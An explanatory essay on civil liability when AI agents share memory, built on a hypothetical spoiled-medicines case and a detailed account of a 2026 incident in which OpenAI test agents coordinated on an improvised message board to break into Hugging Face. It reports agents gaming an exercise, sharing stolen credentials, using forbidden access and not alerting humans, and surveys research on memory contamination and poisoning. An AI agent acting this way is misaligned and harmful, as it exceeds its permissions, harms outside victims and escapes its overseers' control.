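# Who is responsible when AI agents that share memory cause harm

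## How do AI agents share memory, and what does the law ask when harm follows?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. It may search a database, place an order or change the settings of a machine. Companies now run many agents side by side, and the agents often share notes, files or other stored information so that one need not repeat another's work. This saves time and money, but it also means that an agent can do damage by acting on information that came from elsewhere, possibly from another company's agent weeks earlier. Who should bear the loss is mostly a question of civil liability, which deals with compensation, rather than criminal law, which deals with punishment.

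A model is the trained program itself, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working context, which is the text and other data the model can draw on at that moment. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, but they share no information unless someone has built a channel for it. An agent consists of one or more instances together with instructions, tools and, usually, some storage. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives the examples of a radiologist whose agent drafts a first reading of a scan and a traveller whose agent plans the trip. "Agent" is used here as an engineering term and does not imply any legal status. In law, an agency relationship requires both sides to agree,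 and according to Gabison and Xian, current AI agents cannot give that kind of agreement.

In an invented case, three firms, A, B and C, let their agents share storage instructions for medicines through a memory run by a fourth firm, M. C's agent, which controls a cold store, follows a note that gives a temperature of 20°C for medicines that have to stay between 2°C and 8°C. Medicines worth $120,000 spoil. They belong to D, an outsider who has never used the shared memory. D's chance of compensation depends heavily on how the wrong figure reached C's agent and on what records can still be read afterwards.

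### How information passes between agents

AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for developers, uses "memory" broadly to mean any information or execution state that outlasts a single call to a model and that an agent can use later, including conversation histories, instruction files, searchable document collections and stores that several agents use. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, define memory as shared when more than one party can read or write it. They add that sharing creates a different kind of problem, because a fact that one agent writes may guide an action for somebody else.

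The simplest channel is a message. A's agent generates a sentence, and a program delivers it into the working context of C's agent. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents communicate, describes the usual division of labour, in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies and a coder edits the plan, all in text. The messages also serve as an audit log. A person can read them afterwards and, if the system stored the sender and time, see where they came from, but can't tell from the text why the sender produced them or how much they influenced the receiver. Some systems also let agents post messages to a common pool, from which others pick what is relevant to them. Ding and colleagues treat one well-known pool, in the MetaGPT framework, as effectively shared memory, and note that it had no auditing and no rules for deleting or revoking an entry.

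Agents can share memory through common files and databases without any direct contact. One agent writes an entry and stops running, and days later another finds the entry in a search and copies it into its own working context. The two agents may never have run at the same time, and their principals may never have heard of each other. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version in which the memories are ordinary files. Several agents can use one store with different permissions. For example, a company-wide store might be read-only, while a store for a single user also accepts new entries. An audit log identifies the agent and session behind each memory, and developers can restore an earlier version or redact content from the history.

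With a store of this type a person can read a good deal: the note, its earlier versions and its immediate author. Two cautions apply even so. A redaction that properly removes personal data could also remove the sentence that a court would later want to see. And a record of who wrote a note is a different thing from a record of who read it; D needs both. Many systems offer much less to begin with. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents' work can be traced, found that long-term memory systems often give limited support for establishing (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026)

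 where an item came from, whether it still holds and how it influenced later actions. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, makes a sharper complaint about logs that engineers built for debugging: they do not establish who wrote an entry, or in what order the entries arrived.

A third channel runs from an agent to its own successor. When an instance's working context fills up, the system summarizes the history, and the next stretch of work starts from that summary. If the summary is plain text, a person can read it, but it won't show what was left out. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary may omit the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still perform well on general tests of recall. For example, an instruction to keep a medicine at 2°C to 8°C until opening, and at room temperature afterwards, could be shortened to "room temperature".

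Sometimes the summary is not plain text. OpenAI's *Compaction* documents a service that takes in a full working context and returns a shorter one, including an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a post on the company's developer forum, the service keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces the assistant's replies, the tool calls and their results with the encrypted item. The firm using the service once had the readable original, since it had to send it. Whether that original still exists when D's lawyers ask for it depends on the firm's record-keeping.

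Merging goes further because it draws on many sources at once. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a scheduled process announced in May 2026 that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, the process reads an existing store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store in which it merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. If the figure of 20°C arrived after the correct figure, this rule of keeping the latest value would favour the error.

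Afterwards, a person finds a fluent note, often without an author. Ding and colleagues observe that provenance, the record of where information came from and what changed it, is usually the first thing lost when a system consolidates its memory, because it combines many sourced episodes into one unsourced summary. Anthropic's process leaves the old store untouched, so an investigator can compare the old entries with the new note. The comparison may still not show which entry produced a particular phrase, or it may show that every entry was correct and the summariser introduced the mistake. The result is merged state when nobody can separate the contributions any longer.

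The last channel carries a model's internal numbers instead of words. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of one) at each of its layers. It stores some of these numbers in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Normally only text leaves the model. In what Liu calls latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers to another, which continues as if it had done the earlier processing itself. This method is attractive because internal states have more capacity than text. Liu estimates that a token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one internal state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Raw capacity is an upper limit and doesn't measure how much useful content gets across.

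*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies a chain of four agents, all instances of the same model. Each of the first three receives a cache of numbers, reasons for several steps without producing text, adds its own numbers to the cache and passes it on. Only the fourth agent, the solver, writes in natural language. An investigator can read the solver's answer, but can't read the exchange that led to it without special tools for interpreting the numbers.

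Whether such a cache is also merged state depends on the method. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the caches of two agents end to end at each layer, and the receiving model treats the combination as one continuous sequence. If somebody recorded the boundaries, an investigator could at least identify which stretch came from which agent. Other methods in Liu's survey add the incoming numbers to the receiver's own, and an investigator cannot recover the inputs from the sum alone. In D's case, firms A, B and C are more likely to share text, because latent communication needs access to the inside of both models and works best between models of the same design, and because Liu recommends ordinary language for exchanges between organisations. Latent communication is more plausible within a single firm's system, where the defendant may be easier to identify.

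How far a mistake travels through these channels is a question for experiments. The law starts from the people and companies at either end.

### The parties

Six roles matter. The model developer trains the model. The deployer puts an agent into use, and A, B and C are each the deployer and principal of their own agent. The memory operator, M, runs the shared memory and sets the rules on who may write to it, what the log keeps and whether a summariser runs. A tool provider supplies the software or equipment an agent acts through, such as the cold store's control system. The user, who might be a warehouse manager at C, gives the agent its instructions. D is the victim. One company can fill several roles, and M could well have trained the model too.

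Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists separate steps for collecting data, training a model, adapting it to a task, building software around it, testing, release and monitoring. A different company may take each step, possibly in a different country. Control over a system and influence on its results can also lie with different parties. In the paper's example of a diagnostic system, the hospital can switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the company that prepared the data never meets a patient but may have shaped the result considerably.

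These companies use contracts to shift the cost among themselves. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm. A contract between A and M may well decide which of them pays, but it does not ordinarily remove the claim of D, who never signed it.

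Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent because, as the Law Commission explains, AI systems have no legal personality. A claimant must instead find a human being or an artificial person, such as a company, to sue. Where no such person is liable, the Commission calls this a "liability gap". Some scholars would fill it by giving AI systems legal personality, and there are proposals to do so for whole groups of agents. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject this approach and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons. They also reject the view of AI as a mere tool.

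Calling A's agent "careless" is shorthand. The carelessness that counts in law is that of A or of people for whom A answers. They may have chosen the agent poorly, given it loose instructions, or failed to check what it writes into a store that others rely on. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) assigns each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. Responsibility then depends on both that party's causal contribution and what it knew, or should reasonably have known, before the harm.

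### What D has to prove

If no contract covers the loss, D would most likely claim in negligence, the general law of careless harm. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, sets out what a claimant in England must establish. It summarises a legal statement on AI harm from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. American negligence law has much the same core.

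The first requirement is that the defendant owed D a duty to take care. This seems fairly easy to establish for C, which had the medicines in its cold store. It is harder for A, B and M because they may never have heard of D, and the Law Commission considers the duties of companies along an AI supply chain currently unclear.

Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position, and it must be proved separately from causation. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant after its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable standard. The injury may be foreseeable, but the makers may still have met their duty of care, and they would then not be liable in negligence. D could likewise prove exactly where the wrong temperature came from and still lose if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

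To prove causation, D must show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach, and that a loss of this type was reasonably foreseeable. A defendant can argue that a later, unconnected event broke the chain of causation. A might point to C, whose agent changed the temperature of a cold store based on a single note, though a court might well reply that the whole purpose of the note was for others to use it.

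Damage is the loss itself, here $120,000 of spoiled medicines, and it is the one element that nobody in the example disputes.

D bears the burden of proving each element to the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which means persuading the court that each required fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence on any of these facts is evenly balanced, D loses. This is a serious problem for D, who holds none of the records. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, consider agents from several organisations that write to shared memory and find that there may be no party with the whole record. They separate the questions of what happened, what caused the harm and who is answerable. A log is mainly evidence of what happened. It can help show what caused the harm, but it cannot by itself establish that A owed D a duty.

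When a court finds more than one party liable for the same loss, it needs a rule for how much the injured party can collect from each. Suppose the court holds A 60% responsible and B 40% responsible for D's $120,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, D can recover the full $120,000 from A, who can then seek a $48,000 contribution from B. Under several liability, D can recover only $72,000 from A and has to pursue B for the remaining $48,000. The difference hardly matters while both firms are solvent. If B is bankrupt, A bears B's share under joint and several liability, whereas D bears it under several liability.

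American states differ on when joint and several liability applies. California keeps it for economic losses but not for losses such as pain and suffering. Ohio applies it to economic losses only against a defendant with more than half of the responsibility, so A, at 60%, could owe all of D's economic losses while B owed only its share. Neither rule helps D prove that A or B was liable in the first place.

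### Four versions of the medicines case

The loss, the firms and the act of C's agent stay the same throughout. Only the history of the wrong temperature changes.

1. The log shows that A's agent wrote the note, and C's agent would have used the right temperature without it. D has one identifiable source and a but-for cause. What remains is to show that A owed D a duty and breached it, and to deal with A's argument that C should have checked.

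2. A's and B's agents each carelessly wrote a wrong note. C's agent used only one of them, and nobody knows which. If nothing favours either candidate, the probability is 50% for A and 50% for B, which is not "more likely than not" for either. On the ordinary burden of proof D fails against both firms, although one of them certainly contributed the note that spoiled the medicines.

3. M's summariser merged entries into a single wrong instruction, with 60% of the material from A, 30% from B and 10% from C. Nobody can separate the sources. The percentages measure how much each firm put in. They are not probabilities of having caused the error, nor degrees of fault, and the fatal figure could have come from C's tenth. M's position is also open to question, because M chose to run the summariser.

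4. C's agent read both wrong notes, and either was enough to make it set the wrong temperature. Without A's note, B's would have spoiled the medicines; without B's, A's would have. Neither note is a but-for cause, a situation that lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination. Better records would rescue D in the second version, where a fact is missing. Here D may know every fact, and the difficulty lies in the but-for test itself.

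## How does a mistake spread through shared memory?

The wrong temperature in D's case goes through several steps before it does damage. An agent writes it, the store keeps or rewrites it, and another agent retrieves it, acts on it, and may then write the result back into the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence and adds a phase for forgetting and rollback, in which somebody tries to remove the error and restore an earlier state. The record of where the entry came from can be lost at nearly every step.

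### The path of one false entry

Suppose A's agent reads a supplier's sheet that covers two forms of the same drug, a tablet that keeps at 20°C and an injection that has to stay between 2°C and 8°C. The agent writes "store at 20°C" without saying which form it means. The log shows that A's agent wrote the note. But if the note doesn't link to the sheet, nobody can tell later whether the supplier made the mistake or the agent misread a correct sheet, and that affects whom D should sue. The note may also sound more certain than its source. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's stored note sometimes stated it more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited such notes, the agents relied on them less.

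M's summariser may combine the stored note with others. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where a summary transforms stored content and the system later reuses it. This can make the mistake harder to trace. It can also make the mistake worse, because a bad entry that has become a general lesson may rank higher in later searches.

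Retrieval copies the sentence into the working context of C's agent. If the system leaves out who wrote it and when, C's agent has no particular reason to treat it with caution, even though M's database still holds the author and date. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares the problem to what psychologists call source monitoring failure, in which people remember a claim but mistake where they got it.

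C's agent then changes the temperature. The cold store's log will probably show the command and the time, but not the note that prompted it. The agent then writes "medicine stored at 20°C, task complete" into the shared memory. A's mistake now also appears under C's name, so the next agent to search finds what look like two independent sources. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's later work and the agent derives the rule again from its records of that work. The paper does not treat growth as inevitable.

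By this stage, correcting A's note is not enough. Lin and colleagues report an experiment with agents that learned new procedures from old ones. Deleting the harmful procedures restored little of the lost performance. Deleting everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measures part of how an error spreads. Researchers planted errors in the memory of an agent running on Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that handles text and images, and followed them through 20 test scenes. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over an error-free control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the tainted record. Comparing the same task with and without the error is in effect a but-for test. D would find it very hard to obtain such a comparison for a real cold store.

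The same experiment suggests that checking memory against other evidence is a useful precaution. Distortions raised failures by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. In D's case, the other evidence could be the label on the box. It would be easier to criticise C for not having its agent check the label than to criticise A for not foreseeing every later use of its note.

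A correction also has to reach the shared memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors lasted over several turns of a conversation, mostly because the system had written them into memory, and that repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation. A warehouse manager who tells C's agent that 20°C is wrong may therefore fix the current task but leave the incorrect note in memory for later tasks.

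### Four kinds of bad entry

An accidental error can enter memory even when the source is correct, because models sometimes invent facts when extracting information from a text. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests a check in which the system asks the model several times how well the source supports a fact, averages the scores and stores the fact only if the average is above a set threshold. The check reduced false entries across three benchmarks and four models, but it also rejected some true facts that the source only implied. It would give A a decent chance of catching a figure that its agent made up, but not a misprint in the supplier's sheet, because the note would match the source.

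Information that was correct when it was written can become outdated. The manufacturer may have changed the storage instructions last month, or one agent may have updated an entry while another still uses an old copy. D's complaint would then be that someone failed to update the information or set an expiry date, and D could bring it against M as easily as against the firm that wrote the note.

Conflicting simultaneous writes are a different problem, since each agent may do its own job correctly. If A's and B's agents both open a file, change it and save it, the later save can erase the earlier one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reproduced such an overwrite in the scoring software for a coding benchmark, where parallel attempts at one task shared a workspace although nobody had set them up to collaborate. Ding and colleagues point out that database engineers already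 have a standard test for concurrent access, which requires the result to match some safe order in which the writes could have happened one at a time. Because this test already exists, M would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable.

The remaining kind is deliberate contamination, in which somebody plants an entry to mislead an agent later. Weeks can pass between the planting and the harm, so a monitor that examines one session at a time never sees both. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models from nine families and found all of them susceptible to contamination that persists across sessions, at rates from 20% to 100%. False facts that conflicted with a model's training tended to correct themselves, but planted preferences did not. An agent might therefore be harder to mislead about a well-known medicine than about an obscure one. M could argue that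 the attacker, not M, caused D's loss, but that argument weakens as the danger becomes better known and safeguards become more common.

### Staged experiments

In a negligence claim, experiments like these can help show that a reasonable firm would have foreseen the risk and had a practical way to reduce it. But a paper from November 2026 is poor evidence of what M should have known in March, and a firm that runs a warehouse may not be expected to follow the research as closely as one that sells agent memory.

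The most useful study for D's purposes is *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined accidental contamination between users who share an agent. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing database queries, and the other worked in a simulated Slack workspace. Both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers wrote 34 instructions that made sense for one user but could mislead another. For example, one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong patient count.

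The researchers paired each instruction with up to three later tasks that the agent completed correctly when it had not seen the instruction, and ran every pair three times. The stored instruction changed the outcome in 57% of runs in Slack, and in 60% and 71% of runs on two sets of hospital records. The researchers chose instructions and tasks that would conflict, so these figures don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary offices. But they show that one user's harmless remark can produce a wrong answer for another, which is close to what D would have to prove about foreseeability. In one of the hospital datasets, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, so the later user would have had no warning.

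Yang and colleagues also tested a filter that rewrites each interaction before storage to remove local preferences and conventions. In Slack, it cut the contamination rate from 57% to 6%. The filter was less effective on the hospital records, where the rates fell from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because it cleaned the text but not the program code that the agent had stored with it.

These differences matter for causation. If D says that M was careless not to use such a filter, D must also show that the filter would probably have prevented the loss. On these figures, it would have prevented about nine in ten of the failures in the Slack dataset, just over half in the first hospital dataset and about a third in the second. If a court took the last figure at face value, D would lose on the balance of probabilities even if M had plainly been careless. A court would not apply group averages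 so mechanically, but M's lawyers would certainly cite them.

Labels may not be enough either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the shared memory named the user behind each preference, and the agents had instructions to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. The agents, which ran on models from several developers, still sometimes applied those preferences to the wrong person. In the coding examples, an agent followed another user's naming convention and broke its own user's rule. A firm that carefully records who wrote what improves D's chances of tracing an error, but it may not do much to prevent one.

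Claims about "memory contagion" need more caution than they usually get. Zewen Liu's *Memory Contagion* (2026) is narrower than Ding and colleagues suggest when they cite it as evidence that an evaluator's bias passes through shared memory to later agents, with no safe level of contamination. Liu had a model produce four answers to each of 20 open questions and, for each question, kept the answer that scored best with an evaluator that favoured long answers. A second agent then worked from a memory of the kept answers. Liu measured the distance between this agent's behaviour and that of the same agent with an unbiased memory, where zero means no difference.

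The distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) on an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, and zero on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was also zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu tried that model with only one random seed. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. Liu found no "safe level" of contamination, but the lowest contaminated share tested was 20% of memories, where the effect of length was already detectable.

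When a model summarised the memories before reuse, the effect fell by 84%. This doesn't help M much, because a summary shortens long answers almost by definition but has no similar tendency to turn 20°C into 5°C. The study is also weak support for D, since a preference for long answers is a matter of style and the newer models did not adopt it. It suggests that a firm's choice of model can itself be a precaution.

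### Evidence from running systems

Two studies come closer to practice, although neither followed an accident among real customers, such as the Hugging Face incident involving OpenAI's agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in live operation but with artificial data and a single customer account. The group that built the service ran the tests itself and published some unflattering results.

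The scope test checked whether agents in four groups of six could read entries meant for others. A search filter meant to keep results within a group let through another group's entry in 72 of 164 searches, or 44%. Those searches used a key with access to the whole account, so the figure reflects a leaky filter more than a breach of permission. A smaller test did find a breach, in which an agent without the necessary permission fetched another group's entry by its identifier. The service had identified the agent but didn't use that identity to decide whether to allow the request. The operator fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests. This evidence helps a claimant because it shows that an ordinary test could reveal the fault and that the operator could fix it quickly.

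To test how the service handled contradictions, the researchers had agents write 200 pairs of incompatible facts. The service accepted both entries in 90 pairs, and each time it marked the older one as out of date. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the contradiction detector could examine them, mostly because a filter classified them as duplicates. Some were close to duplicates because the test data was repetitive, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the filter from that of the data. The danger for D is that the filter could reject a correction and leave the mistake in memory, because "store at 20°C" and "store at 5°C" are nearly the same sentence.

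In the provenance test, the researchers built 50 chains of four entries, each entry derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its start with the correct writer at each step. But the test program itself had recorded each entry's parent, so the result shows only that a commercial service can preserve these links when agents supply them. It doesn't show that the service can recover them after a summariser has merged the entries. Still, the result makes it harder for M to say that keeping a chain of authorship is impractical.

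In the propagation test, agents in the same group found a new fact in 117 of 120 attempts, and outsiders found it in none of 80. In a separate timing test, new entries became searchable a median of 0.83 seconds after the service finished writing them. Daily human review would be far too late to stop an error from spreading, so a careful operator would have to hold risky entries until somebody had checked them.

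*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 and had lasting memory, email, chat and control over their own files. The results are individual cases and don't show how often failures occur, but in several cases one agent triggered another's behaviour.

In one case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages. The researcher owned neither agent, but the exchange used the owner's computing resources. An owner could have foreseen a loop once two agents were able to answer each other, and a limit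 on messages or running time would have been an easy precaution.

In another case, an outsider kept control of a document that the agent Ash used as a source of rules. Ash acted on harmful changes to the document and, without being asked, sent the link to a second agent. The outsider acted deliberately, but Ash extended the outsider's influence through ordinary sharing.

Sharing could help too. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers on a machine with a different set-up. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's requests for access to files looked like manipulation, and Mira became more cautious. In a less reassuring case, someone claiming to be the agents' owner emailed to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and each treated the other's agreement as support. But both had checked it by asking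 the chat account that the sender said was compromised. Two agents that rely on one source provide little more evidence than one, and a firm that counts their agreement as an independent check may be taking less care than it thinks.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's actions trigger another's. An earlier episode in their laboratory shows that people can also misread the cause of events as they watch them. When some agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It later turned out that a human user had been prompting them every few messages to continue.

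## What happened when OpenAI's agents shared a message board?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Each agent was a single instance working on its own cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Unlike the staged experiments, this incident had an outside victim, and it left much fuller records than D could expect in the medicines case.

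Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

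### How the board began

In the exercise, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for help and for ways to cheat.

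The agents left their messages in an internal service that supplied software packages to all of them. That made the service a shared memory and OpenAI its memory operator, although nobody at OpenAI had intended agents to communicate through it.

OpenAI dates the first such message to 12 May, during the training of research models that it did not plan to release. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The next security problem came on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents took down the package service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. It approved new tests on 7 July, and by the next evening the agents had another board.

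This history would help Hugging Face in a negligence claim. OpenAI had about six weeks between its team's observation and the new board, so it could hardly claim that communication between agents was unforeseeable. It could argue that it had no reason to expect a break-in at another company from messages about test answers, but the forbidden internet access weakens that argument.

### Who did what

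An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on 8 July by asking for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the second agent could take over the research, so it put its findings and unfinished projects into a file and posted the file in pieces. The second agent read the file and decided it didn't need to repeat an inspection the founder had already made. It then became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had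 received work that originated with the second agent, either directly or through other agents. Through a handover like this, an agent's work, including any mistakes in it, can affect what other agents do after its own run has ended.

The search that led to Hugging Face also seems to have started with the founder. On 9 July it found a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found working credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two credentials at this point, while OpenAI counts 14. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 gained much deeper access and became one of the attack's main coordinators,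 assigning parts of the work to others.

Most of the agents were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them. They could already work out the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined it, though their level of participation varied a good deal and some may have taken part only briefly. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model listed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, a direct assignment or division of labour for 25, and a wish to help other agents for 21. If those labels are roughly right, most of these agents were doing more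 than following another agent's orders.

A few agents refused or hesitated. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and concluded that it would not take part. Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

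The agents also sometimes restrained one another. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object. Agent 38148c, which had supplied the stolen credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped running at once. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after some agents had turned back to its internal network. The company connected this to the Hugging Face attack the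 next day and announced the link on 21 July.

The agents had been active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found they had reached five customer datasets, an internal database, service credentials and a small number of code repositories. OpenAI says some of its agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Neither Dubach nor OpenAI gives a monetary value for the damage, which a court would need before it could award compensation.

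### What six days of investigation could establish

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Using both, they could match a message to the agent that wrote it and often to the agents that read it.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an AI agent search for each one's author. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. This worked even though the agents had chosen their own names and nobody had designed the board for record-keeping. In the second version of the medicines case, D fails because this kind of evidence is missing.

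The investigators also had a model grade, from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed what its reader did next. These grades are useful evidence of influence, but the model inferred them from the transcript. Nobody reran the agents without a given message, which would have been a but-for test like the one in *MemDoctor*.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation for access to the records. On their first visit, at the end of July, they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more. During the second visit, they found that this collection held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. For a third visit in mid-August, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A claimant who accepted the earlier collection would have missed most of the evidence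 without knowing it. Courts can order a defendant to disclose documents, but the claimant needs some way to tell whether the set is complete.

Even the final set covered only a little over 90% of the board activity from 7 to 13 July, and some records were unreliable. There was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them. They caught several of its mistakes and expected others remained. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a sweep by this model, so it is an estimate. A defendant's lawyers would ask how many of the 700 a person had checked.

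The terms of the investigation also limited the report by allowing OpenAI to redact information that was not public. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders had affected some judgment calls in the drafting. More important for a negligence claim, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so the report, though very detailed about the agents' conduct, leaves largely open whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

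The most useful evidence on that question comes from OpenAI itself. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is close to an admission that monitoring would have prevented the attack. However, the statement concerns the system in use in August, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight from the investigation. The version available in early July might have done worse.

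OpenAI has since required such monitoring in tests where models at least this capable use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. American federal courts generally do not accept later safety measures as proof of earlier negligence, but a claimant may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

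### One company or several

Hugging Face would not have to work out which of 700 agents did the damage, because OpenAI ran them all and would be the likely defendant. OpenAI chose the exercise, operated the service that carried the messages and approved new tests after the outage. Ordinary negligence law would determine whether those decisions make it liable.

The but-for test is much easier to apply to the company than to its agents. Without the founder, the agents would probably still have had a board, since other agents had set up a less popular one about five hours earlier without the founder's knowledge. Without any one of the 700 attackers, the attack would almost certainly have continued. Agent 38148c is a harder case because it supplied both the credentials and the first successful method, but another agent might have found them a few hours later. If OpenAI had kept the tests suspended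 until it understood the earlier board, there would have been no attack in July.

OpenAI could try to reduce any damages it owes by arguing that others contributed to the harm. It could point to the impossible tasks in the exercise, the credentials somebody had left exposed, or the flaws in Hugging Face's own software that the agents exploited. The last argument looks weak, because the flaws were previously unknown and a company is not careless merely because its software has a flaw.

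Suppose that A had run the founder, B had run 38148c and C had run JAN183411, while M operated the package service. Hugging Face would first have to discover that these firms were involved. In the real case, it learned the source only when OpenAI traced the activity to OpenAI's own systems. Here, each firm could recognise its own agents but perhaps not the others', and an outsider could not tell from a name such as 38148c who pays for the agent.

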